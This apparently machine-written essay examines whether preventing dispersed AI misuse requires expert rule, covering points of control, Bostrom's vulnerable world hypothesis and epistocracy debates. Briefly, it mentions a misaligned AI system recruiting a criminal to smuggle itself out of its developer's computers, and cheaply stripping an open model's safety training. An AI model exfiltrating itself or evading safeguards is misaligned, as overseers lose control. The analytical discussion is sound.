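# Does preventing dispersed AI misuse require rule by experts, and could such rule be legitimate?

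## Dispersed misuse and the kinds of expert authority

Dispersed misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is deliberate harm that any of very many individuals or small groups could do with an AI model. A lone programmer might have a model break into a hospital's computers, or a handful of people might use one to plan how to make a pathogen. Some researchers conclude that, as models improve and spread, only a central authority run by experts can prevent a catastrophe of this kind. Their critics answer that industry would capture such an authority, that it would misjudge the danger, or that it would have no right to rule. The technical dispute reflects an old one in political philosophy about whether knowing more gives anyone a claim to govern, as Plato thought it did.

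### What dispersed misuse covers

One way to sort the harms of AI is by who intends them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, defines misuse as a user instructing an AI system to cause harm against its developer's wishes, and misalignment as the system itself knowingly causing harm that its developer did not intend. The two need different remedies, because checking customers' identities can stop a criminal but does little about a system that acts against its makers. Some cases combine the two. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help smuggle it out of the company's computers.

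Progress against misalignment may make misuse worse, because a system that reliably does what people want is also a better tool for people who want to do terrible things. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle.

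Dispersed misuse excludes misuse by governments. States are few, and other states can monitor them, bargain with them and threaten retaliation. These methods work poorly against what *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) calls the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Such people are rare, but if enough people have the means, even a tiny share of them is a significant number of attackers. Developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 independent experts. Governments can afford this but lone attackers can't, so most controls on AI restrict individuals more than states. In practice, state and non-state misuse sometimes overlap, since criminal groups and state-associated hackers already use the same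 commercial models.

Most documented misuse consists of scams, fake intimate images and cyberattacks, but the case for drastic control rests on rarer, much larger harms, especially biological weapons.

### Six points of control

Someone could step in at six points between the making of a computer chip and the aftermath of an attack.

1. At the chips, control demands that manufacturers build limits into the hardware, so that nobody can use it for a training run above a set size. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes several such mechanisms and concedes that one promising design still needs considerable research.
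2. At training, the process that produces a model, control demands that developers report large runs or ask permission for them. The usual yardstick is the number of arithmetic operations in the run. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, note that European Union law presumes a "systemic risk" above 10<sup>25</sup> operations.
3. At the model's weights, the numbers that make up a finished model, control demands security against theft and a rule about which models developers may publish. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists both measures.
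4. At a hosted model, which customers reach over the internet while it runs on the company's own machines, control demands that the company vet users, watch for dangerous requests and cut off offenders.
5. At physical materials, control demands that sellers of made-to-order DNA, hazardous chemicals and laboratory equipment check their buyers. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored firms supply DNA as a service, in place of a market where anyone can buy a machine to make it.
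6. After an attack begins, the task falls to hospitals, utilities, software makers and emergency services, which have to detect it, limit the damage and recover. This is part of resilience, and it restricts nobody's access to anything.

Control at the early points could give the widest coverage, but it would also intrude most on ordinary life. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, an essay by an AI researcher who favours open models, objects that people train models on the same graphics processors that run computer games, and can pool them over the internet. Effective control of chips would then have to extend to personal computers. Hobbyists who pool their processors are unlikely to match a leading company, but a model can be dangerous without being among the most advanced. *Small models, big threats* (2026) calls computing power an increasingly limited proxy for risk,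 and Toh and Jain would use it only as a floor when classifying models.

Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone. A company that hosts a model can slow down a suspicious user, revoke access or repair a safeguard, but it can do none of this to copies that strangers have downloaded. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), for under $200 of computing. The effectiveness of controls on hosted models therefore depends on whether other developers publish their weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the most capable ones, depending on the ability. If that gap persists, a company that withholds a dangerous ability from unvetted customers delays their access by only about that long, unless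 other developers also withhold their weights.

Hosting also fails to restrict insiders. Howard objects that staff with the full model have far more power than customers with limited access. Amos Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, likewise wants safeguards to cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

Controls on physical materials have support from both camps. Howard, who opposes licences for models, grants that DNA printers might need hardening and calls that "a much smaller and less invasive job" than restricting the world's computers. Hardening them would not prevent cyberattacks. Even for attacks that do need physical materials, *Small models, big threats* warns that finding the critical ones across many unconnected industries is a formidable challenge.

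Few people now think prevention alone will be enough. The Singapore document made resilience a separate research priority in 2026 because growing misuse had exposed gaps in prevention. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), on open-weight models, argues that resilience must reinforce efforts to govern AI at the source, not replace them. Whether it could replace them is one of the main disputes.

### A ladder of expert authority

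All these controls need people who understand the technology. How much power those people should have is a separate question, and "expert authority" can mean anything from writing advice to running a government.

Experts have the least authority when they only advise. In *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion*, the philosopher Jeffrey gives the example of the US Congress drawing on recommendations from public health specialists when it writes a health law. The law binds people because elected members passed it, and those members were free to ignore the specialists.

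At the next level up, experts set technical standards under a law. Jeffrey's example is the European Chemicals Agency, which in effect decides how concentrated certain ammonium nitrate products may be. Elected bodies decided that dangerous chemicals should stay off the market and gave the agency's chemists the task of setting the limit, which national authorities enforce.

Experts have still more authority when they can license or veto. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out in a discussion of AI rules that the US Federal Aviation Administration must approve a new aircraft before it flies. A refusal stops the project, but the manufacturer can challenge it, and Congress can rewrite the law under which the agency acts. A system can also work as licensing without being called that. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes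 the US order of June 2026 on frontier models (those at or near the highest level of capability) as stopping short of formal licensing, but in October Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* called the resulting system "de facto" licensing.

At the highest level of expert authority, experts choose the aims. A central bank told to keep inflation near 2% chooses only the means. If it could also decide how many jobs to give up to lower inflation by one percentage point, with nobody able to correct it, it would be choosing the aims as well.

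Only this top rung and a veto without appeal amount to expert rule. Philosophers call it epistocracy, and the political scientist Robert Dahl called government by a specially qualified minority "guardianship". Vandamme (2019), in *What's Wrong with an Epistocratic Council?*, examines a proposal by the philosopher Jason Brennan that shows how a veto can become rule. Any citizen could join Brennan's council by passing a rigorous exam, and the council could strike down any legislation. Citizens would vote on what the exam should test, but after that the members would answer to no electorate.

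Vandamme notes that scholars disagree about whether central banks and other unelected bodies that answer to elected ones are democratic or epistocratic. A practical test is whether an elected body can change the experts' aims or take their powers away. If it can, the experts hold a limited mandate. Jeffrey's "limited epistocracy" fails this test because it is limited only in subject matter. Its experts would have authority because of what they know, and their orders would bind even if no elected official had agreed to them. Jeffrey imagines merging the US weather service with the federal emergency agency, so that a finding by the forecasters would trigger emergency powers without action by a president or governor.

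The same control on AI can give experts different degrees of authority. Toh and Jain want an independent body to certify which classes of user may have which models. If a legislature has fixed the classes and a court can hear complaints, this is familiar standard-setting or licensing. A body that wrote its own criteria and heard no appeals would have authority beyond that, although its daily work might look identical.

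### Legitimacy and acceptance

An authority is legitimate if it has the right to decide and to be obeyed. It enjoys acceptance if people in fact regard it as rightful and comply. An authority can have either without the other, but the literature often uses "legitimacy" for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that the sociologist Max Weber used the word for a belief people hold about their rulers, while most philosophers use it for a standard that rulers can fail to meet whatever people believe. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) uses the sociological sense and offers a theory of acceptance, in which recognition depends on whether governance appears reasoned, has an identifiable author and answers for its decisions. Controlling dispersed misuse requires acceptance whether or not the authority is legitimate, because control depends heavily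 on the cooperation of DNA sellers, software firms and laboratories that inspectors cannot watch constantly.

Arguments for legitimacy usually appeal to who authorised a decision, how officials made it, or how well it turned out. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, calls these input, throughput and output. John Locke's requirement that the governed give their consent concerns input, while demands for fair procedure and public reasons concern throughput. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives an influential output argument: an authority is justified if people act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement.

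In theory, experts' strongest claim to authority is their results. But results are hard to demonstrate in misuse prevention, because a catastrophe that an agency prevented leaves much the same record as one that was never coming. An authority over dangerous AI would therefore probably have to rely more on authorisation and procedure than an aviation regulator does, since accidents reveal the regulator's failures.

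Leaving decisions about misuse to AI companies does not avoid the problem of legitimacy. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) proposes a scale for rating the legitimacy of AI governance. The highest rating is for arrangements that a legislature has authorised after deliberation, with public reasons that people of differing outlooks could accept. The lowest is for private actors who exercise something like governmental power without democratic authorisation or accountability to those affected. A company that decides alone who may use a model capable of serious harm would rate close to the bottom.

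### Three steps to expert rule

The claim that preventing dispersed misuse requires rule by experts combines three claims. The first is that someone must control the danger at its source, by restricting in advance who can get the model or the material. The second is that one authority, or a very few, must hold that control. The third is that the people who hold it must be experts with the final say.

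Each can be false even if the others are true. If defenders can block attacks and recover from them quickly enough, there may be no need for control at the source. If control at the source is needed, many separate bodies might still exercise it, as when competing DNA firms each screen their own orders under a common rule. And where control has to be concentrated, elected ministers could hold it and take advice. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, reports that the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. Control can evidently be very concentrated without a council of experts at the top.

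Proof of all three would not settle whether the rulers had a right to rule. The philosopher A. John Simmons argues that even if having a state is better than having none, a particular state may demand obedience only if its citizens have actually consented. Others are less strict about emergencies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Ross Mittiga and Fabienne Peter have asked whether undemocratic decisions could be legitimate when the threat to life is enormous, the evidence about what to do is robust and the democratic process is failing to act. Each of these conditions is disputed in the case of AI misuse.

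There are four competing positions on these steps. Supporters of central control, who draw on Bostrom, hold that some technologies would be so destructive and easy to use that only far stronger policing and global governance could contain them. This argument does not by itself justify putting experts in charge. Epistocrats such as Brennan defend the last step by arguing that political incompetence can justify denying people power over others, even without an emergency. Howard and other advocates of openness reject control of the models themselves. They expect society to be safer if most people have the full technology, since most are well-meaning and can use it to defend one another. Defenders of a limited mandate would let experts run controls at the source where the evidence supports such controls, while elected bodies set the aims and keep the power to end the arrangement.

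## The case for central control of dangerous capabilities

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put a ball back. Nearly all the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (harmful in part). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes the fact that humanity has not drawn one yet to luck, since no policy prevented it.

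Bostrom illustrates what a black ball might be like by changing one fact about nuclear physics. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He supposes instead that a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough. Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep these "easy nukes" secret, but he would have had to tell his colleagues why in order to persuade them not to publish. If the government had closed the physics departments, idle students would have guessed the reason, and scientists abroad would have discovered the method themselves. A ban on glass and batteries would probably have become politically possible only after a few cities had been destroyed. In the version he calls optimistic, order survives through police raids, paid informers and harsh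 punishments such as on-the-spot execution for owning forbidden materials.

*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) collects facts that make the example less fanciful. The energy released by a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 to buy as electricity. Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, thought a crude weapon would be fairly simple to build for anyone who had the plutonium. Cities are protected largely by the scarcity of that material.

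The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is roughly the world as it is now. States can't watch people closely enough to make grave crimes virtually impossible, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and among billions of people there are some, the "apocalyptic residual", who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

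Dispersed misuse corresponds to Bostrom's "Type-1" vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the default condition, the apocalyptic residual is extremely likely to cause devastation. The more destructive the technology, the harder it can be to use and still pose this threat. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if they could make a pathogen that kills billions in the same time, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

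### From restraint to surveillance

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restrict technology, change people's motives, police individuals far more effectively, or govern states far more effectively. He expects little from the first two.

He thinks halting technology in general would be a catastrophe in its own right, because it would end inventive work almost everywhere. He prefers selective restraint. Governments could discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, for instance, since slightly cheaper nuclear power isn't worth an easier route to the bomb. They could also speed up protective work such as disease monitoring. These measures would give people more time to prepare, but they would not solve cases in which attack stays easier than defence however long people work on both.

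Changing people's motives fails because so few attackers are needed. Bostrom estimates that even halving the "apocalyptic residual" (the people who would cause mass destruction if they could) would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether devastation would take one attacker or many thousands, so he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers lowers it by 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is 10% of the range if the uncertainty spans three orders and 5% if it spans six. The same reasoning applies to any partial measure. Even stopping 99% of attackers lowers the number by only two orders of magnitude, which would cut the risk by a third if the uncertainty spans six.

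Bostrom therefore turns to preventive policing, the capacity to intercept, with extremely high reliability, anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction. He illustrates it with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a deliberately Orwellian-sounding "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that run continuously. Software classifies what the wearer is doing and sends suspicious scenes to a monitoring station, where an officer can question the wearer or dispatch the police. If the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, he estimates, the system could cover everyone for less than 1% of world output. He argues that global governance is also needed, because a single state that refused to take part could shelter an attacker whose pathogen kills billions elsewhere.

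Bostrom also worries about timing, because a surveillance system takes years to build, while a blogger might explain how to turn last week's laboratory result into a weapon, leaving hours or days to respond. He suggests that states might build the capacity early and leave it mostly unused, but admits that this amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism" and is risky even if nobody intends to abuse it. He also concedes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority crush unpopular ways of living. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, he adds, there might be no rival left to demonstrate a better alternative.

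Bostrom's paper is an analysis, though readers often take it for a manifesto. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it's false. He says the hypothesis gives one reason for stronger policing and global governance, and declines to judge whether that reason outweighs the reasons against. He would start with partial measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that the essay presented Bostrom as an advocate of positions he only analyses. Another participant in the exchange pointed out that very good vaccines or protective equipment could also deal with a biological black ball without mass surveillance, and the commenter agreed that there are many possible solutions.

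### The arithmetic of many holders

A simple model shows why the case for central control grows stronger as more people gain a dangerous capability. Suppose N people have it, and each independently misuses it with probability p over some period, such as a year. The chance that nobody misuses it is (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>, so the chance that at least one person does is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, so let p be one in a million. The chance of misuse is then 0.1% if a thousand people have the capability and 63% if a million do.

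A gate that stops 99% of misusers lowers p from one in a million to one in 100 million. Among a million holders, the risk then falls from 63% to about 1%. If the number of holders grows to 100 million, the risk returns to 63%, and lowering it to 1% again would require a gate that stops 99.99% of misusers.

Gatekeepers can also abuse the capability themselves, or use their control of it to dominate everyone else. Let a be the chance of this, and q the share of misusers who slip past the gate. The chance that something goes wrong is then 1 − (1 − a)(1 − qp)<sup>N</sup>. The gate raises total risk if a is greater than 1 − [(1 − p)/(1 − qp)]<sup>N</sup>. For a gate that stops 99% of misusers, the figures are:

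| Holders | Risk of misuse with no gate | Risk of misuse with the gate | Chance of abuse above which the gate adds risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% | about 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% | about 63% |
| 100 million | almost 100% | 63% | almost 100% |

If only a thousand people hold a capability, a gatekeeper with a one-in-500 chance of becoming a tyrant increases the overall risk of disaster. Once a million people hold it, a gatekeeper reduces that risk as long as its chance of becoming a tyrant is below 63%. This comparison treats lasting tyranny and an attack as equally bad. If tyranny would be ten times worse, the 63% threshold drops to about 6%.

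Comparing a gate with no gate doesn't settle whether a single authority should run it. Suppose a single authority lets 1% of misusers through, while a group of competing firms lets 5% through because rejected customers try the next firm. Among a million holders, the risk of misuse is about 1% under the authority and about 5% under the firms. The authority is then the better choice only if its chance of abusing its power exceeds the firms' by less than about four percentage points. Nobody can measure either chance that finely, so the choice depends on judgements about institutions.

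A strict gate also turns away honest people. If it wrongly refuses 1% of them, it turns away about 10,000 honest people per million applicants to catch, on average, one misuser. Bostrom imagines that after a few nuclear attacks the public would accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. To meet even that ratio, the gate could wrongly refuse only one honest applicant in 10,000.

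In the model, p should be lower than the share of people with apocalyptic motives, perhaps much lower, because not everyone who wants to cause a catastrophe can. The assumption that people act independently is also doubtful, since one attack may inspire others, and one published copy of an AI model's weights removes the barrier to access for everybody at once. Well-meaning people can publish weights as easily as malicious ones. If each of a thousand scientists independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding that publication is right, there is a 63% chance that somebody publishes. Bostrom and two colleagues named this the "unilateralist's curse", and it is an argument for control even in a world without terrorists.

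### Applying the argument to AI

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, made a related case about AI in milder terms. The 24 contributors came from universities, think tanks, law and companies that the rules would bind, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The contributors pointed out that training a leading model then cost tens of millions of dollars but using one was vastly cheaper, so far more people could misuse such a model than could build it. In February 2023 Meta announced a language model called LLaMA and let researchers apply for the weights. Within a week users had posted the weights on several websites.

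This spread was also harder to manage because developers could not reliably predict a model's dangerous abilities and users kept finding ways around safeguards. Copies of a model might already be in circulation by the time anyone knew it was dangerous.

Anderljung and colleagues proposed moderate remedies. They wanted experts to lead the drafting of safety standards, together with academics and consumer representatives, and wanted developers to report to regulators. They reserved licences for the highest-risk activities and thought that licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive. One precedent they cited was the US programme that requires people who handle certain dangerous pathogens to register and submit to inspections. They warned that a regulator short of expertise would know less than the companies it oversaw, making regulatory capture more likely.

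Two years later, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treated the matter as a national security problem. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt a former head of Google and Alexandr Wang a co-founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper proposes that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI. It argues that terrorists are less predictable than states, so states should limit what terrorists are able to do.

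Proponents of central control doubt that wide access would help defenders more than attackers in infrastructure security and biosecurity. Operators of power and water systems may leave software unpatched for years because the system can't stop running or the software's maker has gone out of business. A cure for an engineered pathogen takes much longer to develop than the pathogen takes to spread.

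Their non-proliferation plan would control three things:

- Chips: states would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, with licences for sales, a record of every transfer and inspectors to check it. A chip could work out roughly where it is from signal delays, and shut down in the wrong country.
- Weights: companies would protect these well enough to keep out terrorists and disloyal staff, though probably not a superpower. An international agreement would forbid anyone to publish the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist.
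- Access: companies would verify their customers, so that a known virologist could get help that an anonymous account could not.

Training a leading AI model resembles enriching uranium, because it requires chips that come from a handful of manufacturers and that inspectors can count. Running a published model is closer to using glass and batteries, which anyone can get, because its weights are files that anyone can copy. Central control therefore has to apply before the weights are published, and it has to cover every developer near the frontier, in China as well as the United States.

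Even so, Hendrycks and colleagues reject a single controller. A government project to monopolise advanced AI would need a huge facility that satellites could see and missiles could hit, and they expect China to attack or sabotage it rather than accept American dominance. They also say that non-proliferation is "not a permanent solution" and is meant to give governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. They accept control at the source but divide it among rival states, and they never give experts final authority.

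### What the critics dispute

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is moving towards easy nukes. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that guns, germs or computer hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, though many people warn of this. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had compared the lethality of weapons per dollar and found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do. Sandberg noted that the heavier weapons need big support teams.

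A flat trend is a good reason not to panic about the present, but it is weaker evidence about the future. The hypothesis concerns a threshold, and no one could have predicted Hiroshima from a chart of the deadliest weapons up to 1944. A capable AI model might also replace a support team, and experiments are needed to find out whether current models can.

Hanson's second objection seems stronger. He fears that extreme scenarios make bad policy, just as lawyers say bad cases make bad law, because it is so hard to weigh unlikely disasters that call for more government against unlikely disasters that call for less. Bostrom says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance because, he says, they are well known. Hanson replies that anyone who looks for new benefits of governance should also look for new harms. In the model above, a is as speculative as p, and an analyst who estimates only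 p will nearly always recommend the gate.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that the urn metaphor makes invention look like a blind draw, whereas technologies depend on one another in ways that people can study. His paper *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes a map of possible technologies that would identify the dangerous ones in advance. Society could then steer away from them, with less need to police everyone afterwards. The plan would require a great deal of foresight from experts. It may also be hazardous, since the apocalyptic residual would want a reliable map of black balls.

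His other proposal is named after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade. Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual, so harsh controls could produce more of the people they were meant to stop. If surveillance made misuse ten times as likely, a 99% gate around a million holders would leave a risk of about 10%, not 1%. His main illustration is fictional, though he also cites scholars of totalitarianism. The effect is more plausible for compulsory neck cameras than for identity checks on people who order DNA. He offers both proposals as additions to Bostrom's policies, not as a refutation.

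Hobson and Corry (2023) make the most political criticism in *Existential security*. They draw on securitisation theory, a school of international relations that studies how people justify exceptional measures by calling something a threat to survival. A threat in this sense is direct and looming, while a risk is only a condition that might one day lead to harm. Because there are always more risks, governments that meet them with methods designed for threats could keep an emergency going indefinitely. According to Hobson and Corry, Cremer and Kemp (2021) had already found this confusion in Bostrom's paper, where exceptional measures target the mere possibility of a threat. Hobson and Corry also ask who gets to speak for "humanity", and fear that a "global security elite" would do so in ways that extend existing international hierarchies.

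Bostrom's partial answer is that he wants policing strong enough to suppress acts that a very large supermajority condemns, and his argument does not support wider social control. Almost everyone condemns releasing a plague, but people disagree about which laboratory work counts as preparing one, and somebody has to decide. His critics are also right that he grants that the hypothesis allows one dominant superpower to impose the scheme on the rest of the world, and that the means need not be fully legitimate.

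### Who should keep the gate

This argument does not require the gatekeepers to be experts. A good gatekeeper lets few misusers through and is unlikely to abuse the position, and knowing virology helps only with the first.

Bostrom's sketches of the system give experts no special standing. In a footnote, he imagines software sending suspicious footage, with identities hidden, to a hundred random citizens, and passing it to the authorities if at least ten of them think it deserves investigation. He also suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system can operate. If two bodies each have a 10% chance of abusing their power, and neither can act alone, the chance that both do so is 1%. This calculation assumes the bodies are independent, which they are not if their members owe their jobs to the same president.

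Hendrycks and colleagues argue that most government agencies lack the expertise to keep up with best practice in AI safeguards, which can change every year. Instead of licences, they suggest a presumption that developers are partly liable when someone uses their models to cause grave harm. They look to a citizens' assembly for the values that AI systems should follow.

Secrecy is a stronger reason to think that controlling access to dangerous capabilities would lead to expert rule. A government that explained exactly why it was restricting some line of research might reveal the dangerous information itself, so the public would have to trust the few people who had seen the evidence. In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* published an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, although the Department of Energy had gone to court to stop it. Its author, Howard Morland, objected to the power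 of "a few designated 'experts'" to declare topics off-limits. If the article had made mass destruction easy, his decision could have been disastrous, but his complaint would still have been fair, because voters cannot correct a judgement if they aren't allowed to see the reasons for it.

However, the need for secrecy does not settle who should have the final say. Technical staff can judge whether a pathogen would spread, but virology cannot determine how many innocent people a state may lock up to stop it. Elected members with security clearance can examine the same evidence in private. The need for speed does not justify permanent power either, since powers that a gatekeeper needs within hours can still expire after a few weeks unless a legislature renews them.

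## The case for rule by those who know more, and its democratic critics

In the *Republic*, Plato compared a democratic city to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm. None of them has learned to navigate, and they insist that nobody can teach it. When one man aboard studies the stars and the winds, they call him a useless stargazer. Plato argued that cities' troubles would not end until philosophers ruled. Hardly anyone now wants philosopher-kings, but many people still find it natural that those with the relevant knowledge should decide, particularly when a decision is technical and a mistake would kill people.

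The philosopher David Estlund, who rejects epistocracy, breaks the usual case for it into three claims. Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, restates them roughly as follows:

1. At least some political questions have correct answers.
2. Some citizens know more of these answers than others do.
3. Their greater knowledge justifies giving them political authority over people who know less.

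Estlund accepts that political questions can have correct answers and that some people know more of those answers than others. He denies only that this knowledge gives them authority to rule.

### From extra votes to a test of competence

In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, Estlund (2003) regards John Stuart Mill's version of rule by those who know more as the hardest to refute. In 1861 Mill proposed that nearly everyone should have a vote and that people with more education should have two or more. He did not want the largest class to be able to pass laws for its own benefit without persuading anyone else. He also thought a constitution should openly recognise that some opinions are worth more than others.

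Mill's plural voting scheme deals with Aristotle's objection to rule by a wise few. Even the wisest person usually decides better with the next wisest, so a large group that includes the wise may decide better than the wise alone. Mill keeps the large group but gives more votes to those who know more. Estlund adds that Aristotle's point doesn't justify giving the public a vote, because a ruling elite could listen to a broad public debate and then vote among themselves.

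Jason Brennan's argument, which he developed further in *Against Democracy* (2016), starts from juries. Suppose one jury ignores the evidence, another relies on conspiracy theories, and a third convicts a man for being a Muslim. Brennan holds that the defendants have no duty to accept these verdicts, even if a verdict happens to be correct and even if the same jurors handled every other case well. He generalises this into what he calls the competence principle, and the argument then runs:

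1. It is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, through a decision that incompetent or morally unreasonable people have made, or that anyone has made in an incompetent and unreasonable way.
2. Governments constantly make decisions with such effects, and voters choose the governments.
3. Many voters are ignorant, irrational or morally unreasonable about politics.
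4. Universal suffrage is therefore unjust, and a system that excludes incompetent voters, perhaps by means of an exam, would be less unjust.

Brennan relies on what he calls an "anti-authority tenet", that incompetence is a reason to deny people power over others. He does not claim that knowledge entitles anyone to rule. He admits that a voter exam would be unjust, since reasonable people will disagree about where to put the pass mark, but he thinks it less unjust than letting incompetent voters have power over others.

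### Why catastrophe looks like the best case

In the debate that includes Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), the philosopher Loren Lomasky argued that voters who can't judge policies can still throw out a government that has done badly, and that this is good enough. This is a decent defence of elections when the damage is visible and repairable. It doesn't help much against an engineered plague, because the survivors may have no working government left to replace.

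Catastrophic technology also involves facts that most people can't assess. There is a correct answer to whether a given mutation would let a virus spread through the air, but very few voters could find it. So the claims about truth and knowledge, which are contentious in debates about taxation, look almost undeniable here. And since the decision might kill everyone, the competence principle fully applies to it.

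Robert Dahl, the best-known critic of guardianship, granted much of this. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship*, Dahl (1985) said that probably no other policies support the idea of guardians better than those on nuclear arms. He had been gloomier in a 1953 essay, extracted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016), where he wrote that secrecy had put decisions of enormous consequence in the hands of a few people. He thought then that atomic energy belonged to a growing class of problems for which traditional theories of democracy had "no rational answer".

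However, the competence principle that Brennan uses against voters also applies to experts. He imagines a physician who consults a witch doctor, who throws alphabet soup into burning fat and reads the name of a drug in the letters. The physician does wrong to prescribe the drug even if it turns out to be the right one, because the method was so unreliable. If nobody can reliably estimate how likely an AI-assisted attack is, then distinguished scientists who impose drastic controls based on such an estimate also violate the principle. Brennan leaves open whether anyone should rule at all, so his argument can disqualify voters without showing that experts are fit to replace them.

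### Dahl on moral judgement

By 1985 Dahl believed that the argument for rule by experts failed even for nuclear weapons, where it was strongest. Drawing on a 1983 letter from the American Catholic bishops, he asked what someone in charge of the arsenal would have to decide. They would have to judge whether a nuclear war could ever be justified, whether a country may risk one to deter an enemy, when, if ever, to use the weapons and against which targets, and at what point surrender would be better than fighting on. Physics and military science bear on all of these questions but can't settle any of them. Dahl saw no reason to think that the small circle who made nuclear policy had any special moral ability, and suspected that their specialism might even dull it.

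A defender of guardianship can answer that the real circle was badly chosen, and that a society should train people in both ethics and engineering. Dahl replies that no art or science combines the two. He proposes testing anyone who claims to have mastered such a discipline by asking what they would do in a dozen fields of policy and having specialists in each field examine the answers. Experts also depend on hunches about how the world works, which their training does little to improve. Critics needed only common sense to predict correctly that the Soviet Union would copy America's multiple-warhead missiles.

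His most interesting argument is that expertise doesn't protect people from inconsistency about risk. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and another had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saved nobody. Most people chose the certain 200, but when the researchers reworded the same options, most people switched. Sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones. The respondents had been told the probabilities, which nobody knows in the cases that matter most.

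Misuse of biology raises the same kind of choice. Suppose that publishing research on viruses freely saves 10,000 lives a year through faster vaccines, but also adds a one-in-10,000 chance each year of a pandemic that kills 100 million. The expected number of deaths from the pandemic is 10,000 a year, the same as the number of lives saved. Virologists might supply both estimates, but they have no special standing to say whether a society should accept a small chance of disaster in exchange for a steady benefit.

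The best reply to Dahl is that dispersed misuse is morally simpler than nuclear strategy. Nobody has to decide which cities to burn, and practically everyone agrees that people shouldn't release plagues, so perhaps only technical work remains. The aim does seem beyond dispute, but somebody still has to decide how many honest researchers to turn away, how much privacy to give up and how long to delay a useful drug. Whether ordinary citizens can weigh such things well is an empirical question, on which citizens' assemblies provide some evidence. But Dahl's argument requires only that experts have no better claim to weigh them, even if citizens wouldn't do it better than experts.

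### "What makes you boss?"

Estlund's main objection is that knowing more than other people, even about morals, doesn't give experts the right to rule them. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he replies to the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks voters are irrational about economics, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund asks readers to replace Caplan's "economists" with "Catholics". Even if Catholics were right about what the law should be, it wouldn't follow that they had a right to rule everyone else, and the same is true of economists. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), he points out that even if a doctor knows which operation a patient needs, the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

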